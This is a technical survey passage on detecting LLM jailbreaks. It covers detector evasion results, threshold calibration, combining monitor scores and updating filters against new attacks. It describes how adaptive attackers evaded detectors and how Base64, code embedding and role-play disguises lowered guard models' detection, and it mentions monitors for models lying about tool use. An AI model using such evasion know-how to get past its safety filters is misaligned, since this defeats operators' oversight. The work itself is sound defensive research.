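A test with existing attacks can't show how well a detector holds up once people try to get past it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving an attacker full access to the model and the detector, so that the attacker could search for prompts that both worked as jailbreaks and looked safe to the detector. They measured the share of attempts that succeeded on both counts:

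evasive success = attack success × (1 − true positive rate)

Evasive attacks on HiddenDetect, an earlier detector that compares hidden states with a refusal direction, succeeded 78% of the time on Llama2-7B and 90% on Vicuna-7B. Derya and Sunar had a similar result with JBShield, which looks for signs of harmful content and signs of a jailbreak. Its developers had reported that no attacks succeeded in some settings on Llama-3-8B, even when they adjusted the attack to weaken the signs of harmful content and strengthen the signs of a jailbreak. A more carefully adjusted attack succeeded 46% of the time on average and up to 53% in the strongest setting.

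| Detector | Models in the reported tests | Result when the attacker knew of it |
|---|---|---|
| LoD | Three open image-and-text models | No test reported |
| RTV | Llama-3-8B | 7% of attacks succeeded, at 13 times the computing cost |
| MTK | Four LLMs, and image-and-text models | 85% of attacks caught on Vicuna-7B |
| RCS | Three open image-and-text models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | No test reported |
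| AttentionDefense | Phi-2 and Phi-3.5-mini, both under 4 billion parameters | No test reported |

RTV and MTK did much better than the earlier detectors, but their figures measure different things. With RTV, 7% of attacks succeeded overall. With MTK, 15% of attacks escaped detection, but some of those may have failed to jailbreak the model. If the underlying attack worked 90% of the time, as it did against HiddenDetect on Vicuna-7B, about 13.5% of attempts would succeed and escape detection.

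Derya and Sunar think RTV is hard to evade because the attacker has to suppress refusal while keeping the fingerprint of a harmless prompt across several layers and positions. They don't think the number of measurements alone is enough. Attackers in earlier research evaded detectors that used Mahalanobis distance on raw hidden states, which contain thousands of numbers. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that monitoring a single layer lets an attacker hide the signs of an attack in the others.

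In both studies, the team attacked its own detector by adapting a method that optimises a suffix. An attacker with a different method or more time might do better. But the teams had the model's weights and the detector's details, which outsiders usually lack when a company runs a closed model. The results are most relevant to open models, where anyone can download the weights and practise against a published detector before attacking a real service.

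## Setting thresholds and combining signals

A similarity filter measures how close a prompt is to known attacks, and a typicality score measures how well it fits ordinary use. Neither is accurate enough to decide every case alone, so the operator has to choose an action for each combination of results and then decide how strict the thresholds should be.

### Four cases

| | Typical of ordinary use | Atypical |
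|---|---|---|
| Near a known attack | A reworded attack, or a harmless lookalike such as the novelist's request. Send it to a second check. | Probably a variant of a known attack. Block it. |
| Far from every known attack | Almost all ordinary prompts, and any new attack in an ordinary style. Let it through and check the model's answer. | A new kind of attack, or an unusual but honest prompt. Send it to a second check. |

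"Near" here means the actual similarity to the closest stored attack, which the score from a two-class vote doesn't show.

Neither signal catches an attack prompt that looks typical and is far from every known attack. The SafeMTData attacks, which start with harmless-looking requests, are probably of this kind. An operator can't treat all typical-looking prompts far from known attacks as suspicious, because nearly all legitimate prompts fit that description. The operator can still look for signs of the attack inside the model or filter the answer.

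A near match can be legitimate. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested DonkeyRail, a filter for AI agents that read retrieved documents and pass messages to one another. It flags replies whose wording overlaps too much with those documents, because an injected instruction that copies itself would cause such an overlap. Two models each wrote 192 legitimate replies, half of them to users who had asked for a quotation or a reused template. DonkeyRail flagged 70 replies from one model and 98 from the other, including all 123 that reproduced the full text as requested. It also missed 8 of the 19 replies that passed a working injected instruction on to two further agents.

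DonkeyRail compares wording, so an embedding filter would have different error rates. But any filter that measures only resemblance has the same difficulty when a user has a good reason to repeat suspicious text, for example when a moderator asks for a summary of a known jailbreak.

### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

The following example is illustrative, with invented numbers. A service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are zero-day attacks. The similarity filter catches 10 and misses 90. The operator adds a typicality score that catches 60% of the missed attacks and flags 2% of safe prompts:

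- Extra attacks caught: 90 × 0.60 = 54
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.02 ≈ 20,000

The share of zero-day attacks caught rises from 10% to 64%, but only about one alarm in 370 is a real attack.

Researchers in computer security know this as the base-rate problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to systems that look for break-ins in a computer's activity logs. In the terms used here, his formula is

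P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × TPR / (P(attack) × TPR + P(safe) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For the typicality score, it gives 54 / (54 + 20,000) = 0.27%.

Because safe prompts are so much more common, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false positive rate than on the detection rate. Catching all 90 attacks would raise that share only to 0.45%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% while still catching 54 would raise that share to 5%. For half of the alarms to be real, the score could flag only about one safe prompt in 18,500.

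Axelsson's example was a small computer network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, only about 2% of alarms would be real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, and about two thirds would be real at 1 in 100,000. He thought a security officer who kept finding nothing would soon ignore the alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate.

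### Blocking, review and a second check

False alarms cost less if the filter does something milder than blocking. Suppose that a slower second check catches 90% of the attacks it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the safe prompts. The operator could respond to the typicality alarms in three ways:

| Response | Extra attacks stopped | Safe prompts blocked | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block every flagged prompt | 54 | 20,000 | None |
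| Have people review them, at one minute each | Up to 54 | Few, if reviewers are careful | About 334 hours |
| Run the second check and block what it flags | About 49 | About 200 | About 20,000 checks |

The second check blocks far fewer safe prompts than immediate blocking and stops nearly as many attacks. It runs on only 2% of traffic, so even if it costs 20 times as much per prompt as the first filter, it adds only 40% to the total cost of filtering.

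The figure of 200 is optimistic. The safe prompts that reach the second check are those that scored as unusual on the first, and they may be harder to judge than ordinary ones. If the second check wrongly flags 10% of them, it blocks 2,000. The operator should measure the second check's error rate on prompts that the first has already flagged. The two checks should also use different evidence, because a second typicality score would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

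Human review makes more sense when the user doesn't have to wait for it to get an answer. The operator can also delay the most serious response until there is more evidence, such as several alarms from the same account. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes a similar argument about computer networks. When few users are hackers, acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies instead.

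Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, linked the severity of the response to how unusual an input's score is. They tested this on email, using classifiers for phishing and spam. Each email gets a p-value, which is small if few legitimate emails score as high:

| p-value | Action |
|---|---|
| Above 0.10 | Clear automatically |
| Above 0.01, up to 0.10 | Review by an analyst |
| Above 0.005, up to 0.01 | Review by a specialist |
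| 0.005 or less | Block automatically, in a way that staff can reverse |

These limits would be far too loose for the service in the example. For every million safe prompts, up to about 100,000 (10%) could need at least a review, and the filter could block about 5,000. An operator could keep the graded actions but would need to lower the limits and replace most of the human review with an automated check.

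### Conformal calibration

The p-values come from conformal calibration, a way to choose a threshold with a known limit on false alarms. The operator scores n safe prompts that played no part in building the filter, then compares each new prompt's score s(x) with their scores s₁, …, sₙ. If higher scores are more suspicious, the p-value is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores sᵢ ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

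The filter flags the prompt if p(x) is at most α, the false positive rate the operator will accept. Suppose there are 999 calibration prompts and four of them score at least as high as a new prompt. The new prompt's p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005, so the filter flags it when α is 1% but not when α is 0.1%.

The method works because a new safe prompt from the same source as the calibration prompts is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it has at most a 1% chance of being in the top 1%. This requires the prompts to be exchangeable, which means that their order doesn't affect their joint probability. The scores don't need to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

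The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), when no calibration prompt scores as high as the new one. To flag anything at α = 0.1%, the operator needs

1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.001, so n ≥ 999

With only 200 calibration prompts, the smallest p-value is about 0.5%, and a filter with a limit of 0.1% would never flag anything.

A calibration set of 999 prompts is enough to use the method but too small to make the false positive rate dependable. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. An operator has only one set, which may give a threshold that is too low. With n = 999 and α = 0.1%, the threshold is the highest calibration score. If scores are continuous and prompts are independent, the probability that the filter's true false positive rate is above r is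 (1 − r)⁹⁹⁹. About one operator in seven would therefore have a rate above 0.2%, twice the target, and one in 20 would have a rate above 0.3%. With 9,999 calibration prompts, only about one operator in 200 would exceed 0.2%.

Bates and colleagues also developed stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%. With these p-values, the method can detect fewer outliers.

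They also studied the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, which is closer to what a reviewer cares about. They proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit this rate across many tests, works on average with conformal p-values. The procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of m p-values is at most qk/m, where q is the acceptable share of alarms that are false. It then flags the prompts with the k smallest p-values.

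For the service in the example, the procedure would need a much larger calibration set. To flag 54 attacks and 54 safe prompts among a million with q = 50%, their p-values must be at most 0.5 × 108 / 1,000,000 = 0.000054. That requires about 18,500 calibration prompts and a score that catches 54 attacks at that threshold. With 999 calibration prompts, the procedure would normally flag nothing.

Conformal calibration doesn't make a score any better at separating attacks from safe prompts. It only selects a threshold, and a weak score may catch very little there. Bista and colleagues found this with large language models that they asked for the probability that an email was malicious. Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10, so there were few places to put a threshold. They compared conformal calibration with a threshold chosen in the usual way on validation data, aiming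 for 1% false positives each time:

| Scorer | False positives, usual threshold | False positives, conformal | Attacks caught, usual threshold | Attacks caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

In tests on phishing and spam emails, conformal calibration kept the false positive rate below 1% for all three scorers, but GPT-4o then missed nearly half of the unwanted emails. Bista and colleagues would reject GPT-4o for this purpose. Averaging three varied answers from GPT-4o gave 105 different scores and raised the share caught to 73.2%, with 0.5% false positives.

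A similarity filter can have the same limitation, because an unweighted vote among five neighbours has only six possible scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. If more than 0.1% of safe prompts have five harmful neighbours, no threshold on that vote can keep the share of safe prompts flagged within a 0.1% limit without turning the filter off. Weighting the votes by distance or averaging scores over several layers gives the operator more thresholds to choose from.

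### When safe traffic changes

The limit on false alarms no longer holds if live safe prompts differ from the calibration prompts. Bista and colleagues give a bound for this case:

P(false alarm) ≤ α + ε

Here ε is the total variation distance between the two groups, the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of prompts. If an operator calibrates for α = 0.1% and 3% of safe traffic later comes from a new group of users whose prompts the calibration set didn't contain, the filter could in the worst case flag all of these users' prompts. The false positive rate would then rise to 3.1%, or 31,000 false alarms per million safe prompts instead of 1,000.

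Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT to flag 1% of legitimate emails from Enron, a former energy company. It then flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from another public collection. Claude flagged less than 1% of legitimate emails when they switched collections in either direction, so a change of source doesn't always push the false positive rate above 1%.

The shift was larger in Xiao's experiment. He set DonkeyRail's threshold so that it flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from each model. On replies to new request templates, the same threshold wrongly flagged 15 of 192 from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. It also caught only one of the 19 replies that passed on a working instruction, compared with 11 at the default threshold.

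The 192 calibration replies came from only 24 templates, so they varied less than 192 separately written replies would. An operator may have the same problem with a thousand prompts from a few heavy users. A larger set doesn't fix this if its prompts are too alike, as SALLIE's exam questions were.

Tehabsim and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence for jailbreak filters because they tested thresholds on prompts from real users. They chose thresholds that gave a 5% false positive rate on 200 safe prompts from Dolly, a curated instruction dataset, then applied the same thresholds to safe prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot conversations. They tested MTK, which follows a prompt's neighbours through a model's layers; three other detectors that use internal signals; and a perplexity filter that scores short stretches of text.

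With the Dolly threshold, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of safe ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. A linear probe of the hidden states flagged 12.4% to 19.8%. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5%.

A calibration set of 200 prompts is small, but chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. MTK also flagged fewer safe prompts when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated it on an equally small sample from ToxicChat. They found that thresholds set on one collection of real-user prompts transferred better to the other than thresholds set on Dolly did. The Dolly thresholds may have transferred worse for MTK and the probe partly because their stored safe examples also included Dolly prompts, so new Dolly prompts scored as especially safe.

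An operator should calibrate the threshold on recent safe prompts from the service itself, covering its different languages and uses, and then check the false positive rate on later traffic. If that rate rises, the calibration may be out of date. Adaptive methods can move the threshold as new observations arrive, but people may have to keep labeling prompts to check whether the filter was right.

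Even a well-calibrated filter doesn't guarantee any detection rate for attacks, because the calibration set contains only safe prompts. An attacker who finds a new way to disguise prompts can lower the detection rate without changing the false positive rate. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), a classifier trained on plain prompts assigned 78.5% of new plain prompts to the correct one of 14 safety categories, but only 59.1% of adversarially rewritten prompts.

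### What AUROC had hidden

Tehabsim and colleagues then recalibrated the detectors on ToxicChat and measured how many attacks each one caught. The results for MTK, averaged over twelve jailbreak families, were:

| Model | AUROC | Attacks caught, 5% target | Attacks caught, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% |
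| Vicuna | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% |

At a target false positive rate of 1%, MTK missed most attacks on every model, even though its AUROCs look good enough for a working filter. It caught the most attacks on Vicuna, where its AUROC was lowest, but the comparison is slightly unfair because the actual false positive rate was 2.0% on Vicuna and 0.6% on Llama-3. Among all four internal detectors, the highest average share of attacks caught at the 1% target was 41.6%, by the linear probe on Llama-3.

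The averages also hid nearly complete failures on individual attack families. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA, a family of attacks with optimised suffixes, but caught only 0.2% of them at the 5% target. On Llama-2, the share of SAA prompts caught jumped from 11.4% to 100% when the actual false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A small change in the threshold can therefore determine whether a filter misses most of a family or catches all of it.

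On SAA-850, the version with 850 different requests, MTK caught 0.7% of the prompts on Llama-3, so SAA's repetition of one request doesn't fully explain the misses. Without the suffixes, MTK caught 96.9%, which shows that they disguised the requests from the detector as well as the model.

At the 1% target, the perplexity filter caught every SAA prompt on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, while the internal detectors caught almost none. Across all twelve families, it caught an average of only 12% to 17% of prompts on those models, because most of the other attacks were in fluent language. An operator who chose one detector by its average would reject the perplexity filter, even though it catches a family that all the others miss.

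Changing the stored examples also changes which attacks a filter catches at a fixed false positive rate. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious examples with prompts resembling SAA, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. They reset the threshold after each change, so an outdated threshold didn't cause the losses.

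All the attacks in these tests were public, and nobody had tailored them to the detectors. The researchers also had to adapt some detectors to models they weren't originally built for, so the results are a weak basis for ranking the methods. They are much better evidence that a filter's AUROC is a poor predictor of its performance at the low false positive rates a busy service needs.

### Combining scores without using up the false alarm budget

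The simplest way to combine two detectors is to flag a prompt if either one does. If each flags 1% of safe prompts, together they flag between 1% and 2%. To stay within 1% overall, the operator can limit each detector to 0.5%, but each then catches fewer attacks. Adding a second detector helps only if it catches more additional attacks than the first one loses by being made stricter.

A weighted sum lets moderately suspicious scores reinforce each other. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested this rule:

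S_combined(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

The combined score is S_guard + λ × S_OOD. S_guard is the score from a guard model trained on safe and unsafe conversations. S_OOD measures how far a conversation is from the training data ("OOD" stands for "out-of-distribution"), and λ is the weight given to that distance. Suppose λ is 0.05 and the threshold is 2. A conversation with a guard score of −2 and a distance of 90 gets a combined score of 2.5, so the monitor flags it. A conversation with the same guard score but a distance of 55 gets 0.75 and passes.

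Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false positive rate, without using the new kinds of failure to set it. This rule is also sensible for operators because it needs no examples of future attacks.

Their benchmark, MOOD, contains seven kinds of unsafe conversation that they deliberately kept out of the training data. Only one consists of jailbreaks. The others include lying about tool use, writing insecure code and extreme flattery, so the averages describe monitoring of a model's behaviour more than prompt filtering. With monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, and a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the results were:

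| Monitor | Average caught, seven new kinds | Jailbreaks caught | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 61.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 64.7% | 98.4% |
| Guard, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 45.7% | 70.0% | 97.8% |

Adding both scores improved detection by about 7 percentage points on average, but by nearly 24 for jailbreaks. On insecure code and the two kinds of deception about tools, every method tested caught less than 20% of cases. An average over very different failures can therefore understate a detector's usefulness for one and hide that it barely works for another.

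Combining detectors of the same kind didn't help. Feng and colleagues trained five guard models and used the highest of their scores, but this group caught 37.1% on average, slightly less than one guard model. The scores were highly correlated, so the models tended to miss the same conversations. In contrast, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters matched or beat one about 20 times larger when typicality information was added. This supports combining signals that measure different things, such as harm and unfamiliarity.

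Relying on unfamiliarity can cause false alarms. The monitor with Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all of the Swahili conversations, which were machine translations of safe ones. Its 1% false positive rate applied only to conversations like those in the training data, so the gain in detection would be much less worthwhile in a service with many Swahili speakers. Perplexity provided more than half of the average gain, with about a ninth as many false alarms on the Swahili conversations.

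Feng and colleagues corrected most of the problem by adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector. False alarms fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average detection stayed at 44.8%. This is encouraging for operators who know which groups of users they have overlooked, but 7.6% is still well above the 1% target.

### Testing whether any known source explains the attacks

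Conformal p-values can also help an operator decide whether a series of attacks comes from a new source. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, a source is one attack method used against one model. The researchers fit a separate Mahalanobis distance to the hidden states of prompts from each known source, and give every new prompt x one p-value per source:

pₖ(x) = (1 + number of calibration prompts from source k at least as far from its centre as x) / (nₖ + 1)

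A small p-value for a known source means that the prompt would be unusual for that source. The detector, Persist-3, labels a prompt's source unknown only when it can reject every known source, because a prompt from one known method will normally look unusual for the others.

A single prompt can look unusual by chance, so Persist-3 averages −ln pₖ over the last ten prompts for each source and takes the lowest average:

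C = minₖ (average of −ln pₖ over the last ten prompts)

The method raises an alarm if C stays at or above a threshold for three steps in a row. When prompts come from source k, the average of −ln pₖ should be about 1. Suppose the threshold is 2.4 and there are two known sources. If their averages are 1.1 and 4.0, C is the lower one, 1.1, so the prompts are still consistent with the first source. If the averages are 3.1 and 4.0, C is 3.1, and an alarm follows if C stays at or above 2.4 for three steps. The threshold was set using only known sources.

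Two detectors were tested on streams of 1,000 prompts that switched halfway from a known attack method to an unseen one, with each of eleven methods held out in turn. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the switches, and SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream instead of the last few prompts, detected 64.8%. Neither raised an alarm in 1,835 test streams that stayed with one known source. Persist-3 has the advantage that prompts from before a switch stop affecting its decisions after 12 new ones.

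Across the eleven methods, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with distance to the nearest known source, measured as the average evidence against the best-matching source minus the threshold. New methods that resembled even one known method were therefore hard to detect, however different they were from the rest.

The correlation is partly expected, because Persist-3 raises its alarm when almost the same quantity as the distance is high. It shows that the detector behaves as the theory predicts, but an operator can't calculate the distance for an attack method that hasn't appeared yet. If a new source produces the same p-values as a known one, no detector that uses only those p-values can tell them apart, even with more calibration.

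The researchers also measured what these detectors add to a filter that has already let attacks through. They replayed stored attack streams against Llama-2-7B, with 1,729 attacks that had originally succeeded. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt in the stream to a stricter check:

| Existing filter | Successful attacks stopped by the filter alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
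| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, a trained classifier | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gain was 7.0 to 10.0 percentage points, and all four confidence intervals excluded zero. For every 100 extra prompts sent to the stricter check, the system stopped five to eight attacks that would have succeeded. Most of the other prompts were failed attacks, so the figures don't show how many honest users an alarm would affect. The figures also hold only if the stricter check stops every attack it receives.

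The larger obstacle to using this method is that every prompt in the streams was an attack. Ordinary safe prompts don't come from a known attack source either, so Persist-3 could easily misclassify normal traffic as an unknown attack. An operator would first have to separate out likely attacks, for example by collecting prompts that another filter has flagged or that come from suspicious accounts. This would miss a typical-looking attack that no filter flags and that comes from an account with no other suspicious activity.

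## Finding new families in live traffic and updating the filter

A new attack may get a high typicality score or set off an alarm from a conformal test for unknown attack sources, but it keeps getting through until the operator confirms it and updates the filter.

### From first appearance to coverage

1. **Notice.** A customer complaint, a harmful answer, an internal attack exercise or a cluster of odd prompts suggests that the filter is missing something.
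2. **Confirm.** A person or a test establishes that the prompts are attacks and describes how they work.
3. **Generate.** The operator turns the few known examples into many related ones, including harmless prompts that look similar.
4. **Update.** The operator adds examples to the reference bank or retrains the classifier.
5. **Test.** The operator checks that the filter catches the new attack, still catches the old ones, and hasn't started to block more safe prompts.
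6. **Release.** The new version replaces the old one.

The period of exposure is the total time these steps take. If an attack circulates for 20 days before anyone notices it and the other steps take two days, halving those two days shortens the exposure only from 22 days to 21. Most published figures on fast updates cover the later steps and leave out the time it takes to notice an attack.

### How a fixed filter goes out of date

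*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a detector loses accuracy. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed a growing share of jailbreaks over the next nine months, rising from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They then retrained the detector every week on its own labels, without further human labelling. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% without retraining. Weekly retraining with correct labels did no better.

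Self-labelling works when attacks change gradually. The detector still catches a slightly altered jailbreak, and retraining on that example helps it catch the next alteration. But if it labels a completely new attack as safe, retraining reinforces the mistake. The test had few such attacks, because about 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, which the researchers sampled by popularity and filled with different harmful requests. Piet and colleagues expect self-labelling to perform poorly if an entirely new technique suddenly appears.

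For that case, a second detector tests what a suspicious prompt does to a model. It runs only when a moderation service has flagged the model's answer as harmful. An LLM then separates the harmful request from the text around it, and the system swaps in ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm. If the resulting answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the surrounding text is probably a jailbreak that works for almost any request. If the model refuses, or keeps answering the original request, the text probably isn't that kind of jailbreak.

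At a false positive rate of 1%, this method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, while the self-trained detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks. But this method caught some attacks with optimised suffixes that the self-trained detector missed. It also partly automates confirmation by showing that the attack works on other requests. It doesn't suit jailbreaks written around a single request, such as a long story that makes sense with only one ending.

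### AdaptiveGuard

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses unfamiliar prompts to trigger updates. In the test that showed Llama Guard's weakness against Base64, its developers also disguised the 100 unsafe prompts in two other ways:

| Version of the prompt | Blocked by Llama Guard |
|---|---|
| Plain language | 72% |
| Split into pieces inside a template (SmartGPT) | 50% |
| Embedded in program code (Code Chameleon) | 20% |
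| Encoded in Base64 | 12% |

The requests were the same in all four versions, so the disguises caused the drop. These weaknesses can change between releases of a filter. In the *GuardrailAgent* tests, Llama Guard 4 caught every Base64 prompt but only 49% of prompts from AIM, a well-known role-play jailbreak. An alarm on either the prompt or the answer counted as a catch.

AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier based on GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. It learned to separate safe from unsafe requests using about 19,000 plain-language prompts. A second training objective used 17,176 jailbreaks to teach it which prompts are unfamiliar. The model computes an energy score for each prompt:

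s(x) = −T ln Σ exp(zᵢ/T)

Here zᵢ are the model's raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe", and T is a constant. The energy is high when neither score is high. Training adds a penalty with two parts:

L = average of max(0, s(x) − m_in)² over ordinary prompts + average of max(0, m_out − s(x))² over jailbreaks

This pushes the energy of ordinary prompts below m_in and the energy of jailbreaks above m_out. In operation, the detector measures the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt's hidden state to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe one. It flags the prompt as unfamiliar if the smaller of the two distances is above the 99th percentile of distances in the training data.

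In a test with ten jailbreak methods, the detector found 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks with a precision of 96.8%, which implies that it also flagged about 3.5% of the 954 ordinary prompts. The test may have been easier than it appears, because the training jailbreaks could include some of the same techniques. All the ordinary training prompts were also shorter than 100 characters, while many jailbreak templates are much longer, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise length.

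After detecting an unfamiliar jailbreak, the system updates the classifier with LoRA. For each jailbreak method, the developers gave the classifier about 50 detected prompts, one at a time, and tested it on another 50. The classifier reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, although the slowest method needed 38. Jailbreaks that used fixed templates were the easiest to learn, while those that used Base64 or translation into Zulu took longer.

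The developers also measured forgetting on the 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of them unsafe. The classifier's F1 stayed within 0.4 percentage points of its starting value and ended at about 85%, compared with 80% when they retrained all the weights. But if unsafe prompts are the positive class, a filter that flags every prompt gets an F1 of 1,280 / (1,280 + 314) = 80%. The fully retrained model may have blocked nearly everything, and 85% is only about 5 points above that baseline. The false positive rate would show what share of the safe prompts each version blocked.

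In another test, the developers trained one classifier on all ten attacks in sequence, and it caught every test prompt for each attack after learning it. They scored each attack only after its own update, so the result doesn't establish their conclusion that the classifier remembered the earlier attacks. To check for forgetting, they would need to rerun the first attack's test prompts after the tenth update.

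### New subjects in ordinary wording

AdaptiveGuard can miss new kinds of harm that need no disguise. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that the security company Sangfor tested it on six threats that had got past Sangfor's own filter. AdaptiveGuard's detector never raised an alarm for two of them, false claims about which country a territory belongs to and misinformation about physical harm, so AdaptiveGuard never updated. The detector marked only 20–60% of the prompts as unfamiliar for the other four.

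A request for a betting strategy can be short, fluent and polite, with no odd wording or formatting for a detector to find. But its embedding can still be far from every stored example if the training data contains nothing about gambling, because embeddings mostly reflect the subject.

Sangfor uses this distance as one way to find gaps in its filter. The system has two triggers for an update. The first is a new jailbreak technique, which the company's blue team, its defensive security staff, finds through customer feedback, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums. The second is a harmful subject missing from the training data. Customers report most of these, but the system also calculates a novelty score for live conversations:

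s(x) = (1/k) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))), summed over the k nearest training samples x′

Here φ(x) is the embedding of conversation x, and k is 10. If the ten nearest samples have an average cosine similarity of 0.55, the score is 0.45. To set the threshold, the system removes each training sample in turn, scores it against the rest, and takes the 99th percentile of these leave-one-out scores. It recalculates the threshold after every update, so subjects added to the training data no longer count as new.

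Even if live traffic matched the training data, about 10,000 of every million conversations would score above this threshold. The true number could be higher, because the training data includes thousands of similar generated prompts, whose short distances to one another lower the threshold. The system therefore groups the high-scoring conversations and sends a group to the blue team only if it has at least 30 members. The team decides whether the group is a new harm, a harmless change in how people use the service, or noise.

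This check limits false alarms but delays the response to rare attacks. If people make a new kind of harmful request three times a day, and half of those requests are above the threshold, the group takes 20 days to reach 30 members.

Distance from the training data also doesn't measure harm, since an honest question about gambling addiction may be just as far away as a request for help with cheating. New harms can also be close to the training data. Sangfor found false territorial claims inside trivial questions, including one about hot pot, whose embedding could easily be close to those of ordinary questions about food. The published results measure the updates, not the novelty score, so they don't show how many new subjects the score found before a customer did.

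### Turning a few examples into many

Once the operator has confirmed an attack, a handful of examples can be enough to catch others like it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed concentrating on catching these later attacks, because attackers had publicly broken many supposedly robust defences within hours of release. They tested six jailbreak strategies and gave the defender as few as one successful example of each. An LLM summarised the strategy behind each example, then applied it to other harmful requests to produce 1,000 new attempts per strategy.

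The best of their five defences fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the results. With one observed example per strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on new prompts using the same strategies and 93.6% on those using altered versions of the strategies. In one altered version, Morse code replaced the Caesar cipher and numeric character codes in the original examples. Most of the alterations are new templates or encodings within a known family, so these reductions don't show that learning one family helps with another.

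When the fine-tuned filter was trained on only the original examples, repeated to give the same amount of training data, attacks succeeded 12% of the time. With generated prompts from 1,000 attempts per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The generated prompts helped a conventional classifier trained on embeddings less, cutting successful attacks by roughly half, and that classifier did noticeably worse on altered attacks than on familiar ones.

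Peng and colleagues set the fine-tuned filter's threshold to keep the original refusal rate, and the filter refused few additional harmless requests. However, the harmless requests in both training and testing came from WildChat, so the false positive rate could be higher on requests from other sources.

A bank of stored examples can also improve quickly. The filter in *GuardrailAgent* caught 3.3% of attack prompts when it had no stored knowledge, and 80% after it had processed about 90 attack prompts and stored those its answer check caught. Detection rose to nearly 100% for several attacks with fixed templates, but stayed much lower for PAIR and TAP, in which an LLM keeps rewriting the prompt. Those rewrites vary more in meaning, so one stored example covers fewer of them. The quick recovery of contrastive scoring may have the same limit.

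Even a one-day update may be too slow for some harms. Peng and colleagues argue that rapid response works best if misuse requires many exchanges, or if people try a jailbreak on minor requests before using it for dangerous ones. It offers little protection when a single harmful answer can cause serious damage.

### Sangfor's update cycle

After confirming a threat, Sangfor's blue team writes a description of it and supplies at least 30 examples. The system then generates about 4,000 training samples, roughly half of them harmless.

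For a new jailbreak technique, an LLM works out rewriting rules from the examples and applies them to plain requests, both harmful and harmless, from a large collection. The harmless samples train the filter not to treat the new form itself as a sign of harm. For a new subject, all the harmless samples are about that subject. The gambling set, for example, includes material that discourages gambling, so a filter that blocked every mention of gambling would misclassify it.

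The system checks the labels and then runs the current filter on each sample eight times. It keeps every sample that the filter gets wrong or classifies inconsistently, along with some of the easier ones. It trains the next version from the original base model on all the data kept so far, including data from earlier threats. This takes more compute than changing a few weights, but it reduces forgetting and makes it easy to discard a failed version.

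The F1 scores then determine what happens next:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| F1 below 90% on the new threat | Generate new data |
| F1 of at least 95%, and no earlier threat more than 5 points worse | Release |
| Anything else | More training by reinforcement learning, focused on remaining errors |

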